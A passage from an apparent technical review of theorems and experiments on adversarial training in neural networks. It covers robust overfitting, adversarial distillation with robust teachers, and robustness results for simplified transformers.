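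Allen-Zhu and Li set the thresholds by hand, raising them by a fixed amount at each step until they are just below 1/√k. This strengthens the theorem on clean training, because the network stays fragile even with well-chosen thresholds. But the theorem on adversarial training partly depends on those thresholds. If they were zero, each pair of ReLU units would output exactly ⟨w, x⟩, and a network of perfectly pure neurons would be the fragile linear classifier. In the worked example, the shortest successful perturbation would fall from 0.083 to 0.001. Removing the mixtures is therefore not enough for robustness without thresholds, and the theorem does not show that adversarial training finds them. Allen-Zhu and Li say that gradient descent raises the thresholds by itself if the data contain enough noise along individual dictionary directions, but they omit the proof because it is much more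 complicated.

The proof assumes a frozen readout, so training cannot reweight the neurons. But a trainable readout could not easily remove the mixtures either, since lowering a neuron's readout weight shrinks its pure part and its mixture in the same proportion. The proof also adds random noise to each neuron before the ReLU, which smooths the ReLU's kink and simplifies the calculation of how many examples training needs. The result does not seem to come from either assumption.

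Starting adversarial training from clean-trained weights makes a "small change" measurable. Comparing the neurons of separately trained networks means little, and even two runs from the same random weights can diverge because training samples its examples at random. Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that starting from clean-trained weights works at least as well in practice as starting from random ones. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the mixtures from the beginning instead of learning and then removing them. They illustrate this with AlexNet but do not prove it.

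The theorem also covers only a short adversarial phase, of about k²/η steps at learning rate η, after at least d^1.01/η steps of clean training. In the worked example, ignoring constants, the clean phase is at least 55 times as long as the adversarial phase. The theorem bounds the weight change only during this adversarial phase, so longer adversarial training might move the weights further.

### Patches

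Li and Li's explanation requires the attack radius to be between the strengths of the two kinds of feature. In their simulation, robust features have strength 2, non-robust features have strength 1, and the radius is 1.2, so an attack can erase a non-robust patch. At a radius of 0.5, an attack could only halve each non-robust patch. The sum that drives the non-robust component's growth would then fall from 15 to about 1.9 instead of to zero, while the sum for the robust component would fall from 8 to 3.4. Growth also depends on the square of each component, so a non-robust component that started with a large enough lead could stay larger.

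Each feature in the model occupies a single coordinate, which matters because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by the full radius. If a robust feature of strength 2 were spread evenly over three coordinates, each would hold about 1.15, and an attacker with a radius of 1.2 could erase the whole feature.

The features are also perpendicular, so a network can learn one without the other. If the cosine between a class's two features were 0.3, a filter that learned only the non-robust feature would respond to the robust one 30% as strongly. Such an overlap might help explain why Li and Li's clean-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 61% of the robust images correctly.

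The analysis uses a one-step attack because there is no formula for the worst perturbation of a nonlinear network. The perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so it is weak while the filters are small, which lets the non-robust features grow first. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the full radius however small the gradient is, so it would probably cancel the non-robust patches from the start. The choice of attack therefore produces the two phases of learning, but not the eventual advantage of the robust features.

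### Hidden directions and clusters

The result for hidden directions requires them to be independent of the rest of the input, as the earlier example with a stronger copy of the signal showed. It depends much less on the squared loss. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use that loss to show that averaging a predictor over the rest of the input never makes it less robust, but a different argument works for any loss. Suppose the attacker can change only the hidden directions. Fixing the rest of the input at each possible value gives a set of predictors. Because of independence, their average loss under attack is at most that of the original predictor, so at least one of them does as well or better. That predictor uses only the hidden directions, and an ℓ2 attacker gains nothing by changing the others.

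In the clustered model, an averaged network can be accurate on clean inputs because the clusters are widely separated. With 100 centres of length 100, the signal in the average is ten times the noise. If the centres had length 5 and the noise stayed the same, averaging would classify only 69% of clean inputs correctly, compared with about 99% for the nearest-centre rule. Clean training would then favour networks that separate the clusters.

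The angles between the centres determine how much averaging reduces robustness. Frei and colleagues allow cosines of order 1/k, while Li and colleagues assume exactly perpendicular centres for simplicity. Suppose the 50 centres in each class had cosines of 0.2 with one another but were perpendicular to those of the other class. Averaging would reinforce the features they share, and the averaged network would withstand perturbations of length up to about 33, compared with 10 if all the centres were perpendicular. The limit for any classifier would still be about 71. Photographs of one class presumably share many features, so averaging may reduce robustness less for them than it does in the model.

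The two theorems also differ in their assumptions about training. Frei and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network already classifies its training examples correctly, and describes a limit that gradient descent may approach at a rate of only 1/log t after t steps. Li and colleagues' theorem covers a finite number of steps but assumes small starting weights.

### Robust overfitting

With enough examples, the networks in these theorems learn patterns that hold for new inputs. In practice, adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, though clean accuracy on new images remains high.

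Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show that a simple change to an accurate but fragile classifier can produce both clean generalization and robust overfitting. The change assigns each training image's label to every point within the perturbation radius of that image. If the classes are more than two radii apart, regions with different labels do not overlap. The new classifier is perfectly robust on the training images and still accurate on clean new images, but new images remain as easy to attack as before.

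Memorising N training images of D numbers each takes on the order of N·D extra parameters, ignoring logarithms. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any robust classifier needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D. Memorising can therefore take far fewer parameters than robust classification, but this lower bound describes a worst case, and classifying photographs robustly may take fewer parameters than it suggests.

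They also prove that training can lead to memorisation. In their data model, each input has one signal patch, equal to a fixed direction multiplied by α for one class and −α for the other. The remaining patches are noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch, by slightly less than α, and the loss combines clean and attacked examples. Training has three stages:

1. The clean examples teach the network enough of the signal to classify clean inputs.
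2. The signal then almost stops growing, because attacked examples contain hardly any of it. If α is 10 and the radius is 9.9, the attacked signal has strength 0.1. With a cubic activation function, its effect on growth is a million times weaker than that of the clean signal.
3. The noise patches are still intact, and every training example has its own, so the network lowers the remaining loss by memorising them.

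The trained network has almost no clean error on new inputs and almost no robust error on the training set, but its robust error on new inputs is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 98.5% clean accuracy on new inputs, 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and 17.5% robust accuracy on new inputs. The attack radius in that simulation equals the signal strength, so an attacker could erase the signal, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy on new inputs.

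This result depends heavily on the large radius. With a radius of half the signal strength, the cube of the signal would fall only to an eighth of its original value, and the network would probably keep learning it. The theorem also excludes training on attacked examples alone, where the network would learn the signal very slowly.

Li and Li restrict the attack to the signal patch to simplify the analysis, but this restriction also helps produce the result. The noise patches in the theorem are much shorter than the attack's radius, so an unrestricted attacker could erase or reverse the noise that the network had memorised, and the training examples would no longer be safe from attack. This problem need not arise with photographs, because each one contains details much larger than the usual perturbation.

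Experiments on network size fit the idea that memorisation needs capacity. Li and Li trained WideResNet-34 networks with width factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10, and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images was 64.2%, 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%, respectively. The gap between training and test accuracy stayed large at first and narrowed gradually in the largest networks. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made small versions of LeNet-5, an early image network, always predict the same class, although clean training worked at the same sizes.

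The theories of purification and replacement describe how adversarial training removes or suppresses a fragile part of a network. Robust overfitting limits what they can explain, because with limited data the same training can also add a new fragile part.

### Why robust teachers can fail

Adversarial distillation can reduce robust overfitting by training a student network to match a robust teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked images. But a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* attributes this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

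The researchers looked for such images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 networks of each design, using six methods and ten random seeds. They called an image unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it at their most robust checkpoints. Unlearnability depends on the network as well as the image. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

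The accompanying theorem uses patch data with two perpendicular robust features, u and v. Most training images contain u, and a few contain v. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to v, so it cannot detect v.

If every training image contains u, adversarial training gives a robust network. If a few contain v instead, robust error on new images that contain u rises to at least about one half. This can happen even if the number of images with v stays fixed as the training set grows. These images still have a high loss after the network has learned u, and the network can reduce that loss only by memorising their noise. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to new images and overpower u.

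A teacher that recognises v is worse for this student than one that does not. The first makes confident predictions on these images, which have almost the same effect as ordinary labels. The second gives each class a probability of one half. The student can match this without memorising anything, so it stays robust for longer than it would take to memorise the images with the first teacher.

This argument requires that the student cannot learn v. If it could, and v were stronger than the noise, it would learn v faster than it memorised any pattern. Real networks can probably learn any feature to some extent, although a small network might learn it too slowly for the difference to matter. Unlike the previous theorem, this one does not need an attack that removes nearly all of the signal, because the loss that drives memorisation comes from the images with v.

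The CIFAR-10 experiments support the prediction about confidence. The researchers compared two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, which is at most 2.3 for ten classes.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Fall in robust accuracy (PGD) from its peak |
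|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| 1.882 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

Across a larger set of teachers, those with higher entropy on these images also tended to have more robust students, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's. These teachers differ in other ways too, so the correlations alone do not prove the mechanism. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Robust accuracy on test images fell with ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but remained stable with an uncertain teacher.

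### Beyond two layers

Several theorems from 2026 concern transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine the parts of an input. All of these theorems heavily simplify the network, and none tracks features through several nonlinear hidden layers.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study one attention layer followed by a frozen linear layer. Each input has one signal patch and a fixed number of noise patches. Attention can help by giving the signal patch more weight than the noise patches, and the network learns to do this at small perturbation radii, where adversarial training behaves much like clean training. Above a radius of about the signal's length divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the perturbations cancel the updates that would distinguish signal from noise. Attention then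 stays nearly uniform, so the network is effectively a linear classifier of the average patch.

In both cases, the network fits its training set and still has a robust error on new inputs of at most

exp(−C·(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²)

where ‖μ‖ is the signal's length, τ the radius, σ the noise in each coordinate and C a constant. This contrasts with the harmful memorisation in Li and Li's model, although the data are similar. The guarantee requires enough examples for the strength of the signal, and it weakens as the radius approaches ‖μ‖. The linear case needs more examples or a stronger signal than the case with working attention.

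Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers transformers with several layers and linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax function. They learn each new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. Every task uses the same Gaussian mixture, rotated differently.

Kumano proves that adversarial training on many such tasks gives a transformer that is almost as robust on a new task as any classifier could be, even if the examples in its input are clean. With T training tasks and N examples per task, the extra error is of order 1/√T + 1/N. Clean training cannot match this, even with unlimited data, unless all the directions that distinguish the classes have the same variance.

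As in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the best clean classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. The best robust classifier uses a larger divisor, here the variance plus a number that grows with the perturbation radius. Suppose two independent coordinates have means of 1 and 0.2 and variances of 1 and 0.01. The best clean weights are (1, 20), and the best robust weights at an ℓ2 radius of about 0.2 are (0.91, 1.82). Switching from the clean weights to the robust ones lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 91.5% and raises robust accuracy from 66% to 82%. The result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues does not apply to this example because, although the label depends on a single hidden direction, (1, 20), the rest of the input is not independent of that direction.

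Kumano's theorem is about reweighting in a deeper network. It guarantees the optimum if the network has at least as many layers as there are different variances among the relevant directions. In a simulation with ten different variances, two layers were already nearly optimal. The main proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. Kumano proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps does so, but only in the case of two layers, at most two variances and a single trained weight matrix.

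Six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention gave similar results in experiments on photographs of classes not seen in training. In two-class tasks from Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

The theorem closest to language models is in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026). They prove that an upper bound on robust error falls as the training radius grows, but their model is a single layer of linear attention that solves linear regression problems instead of processing text.
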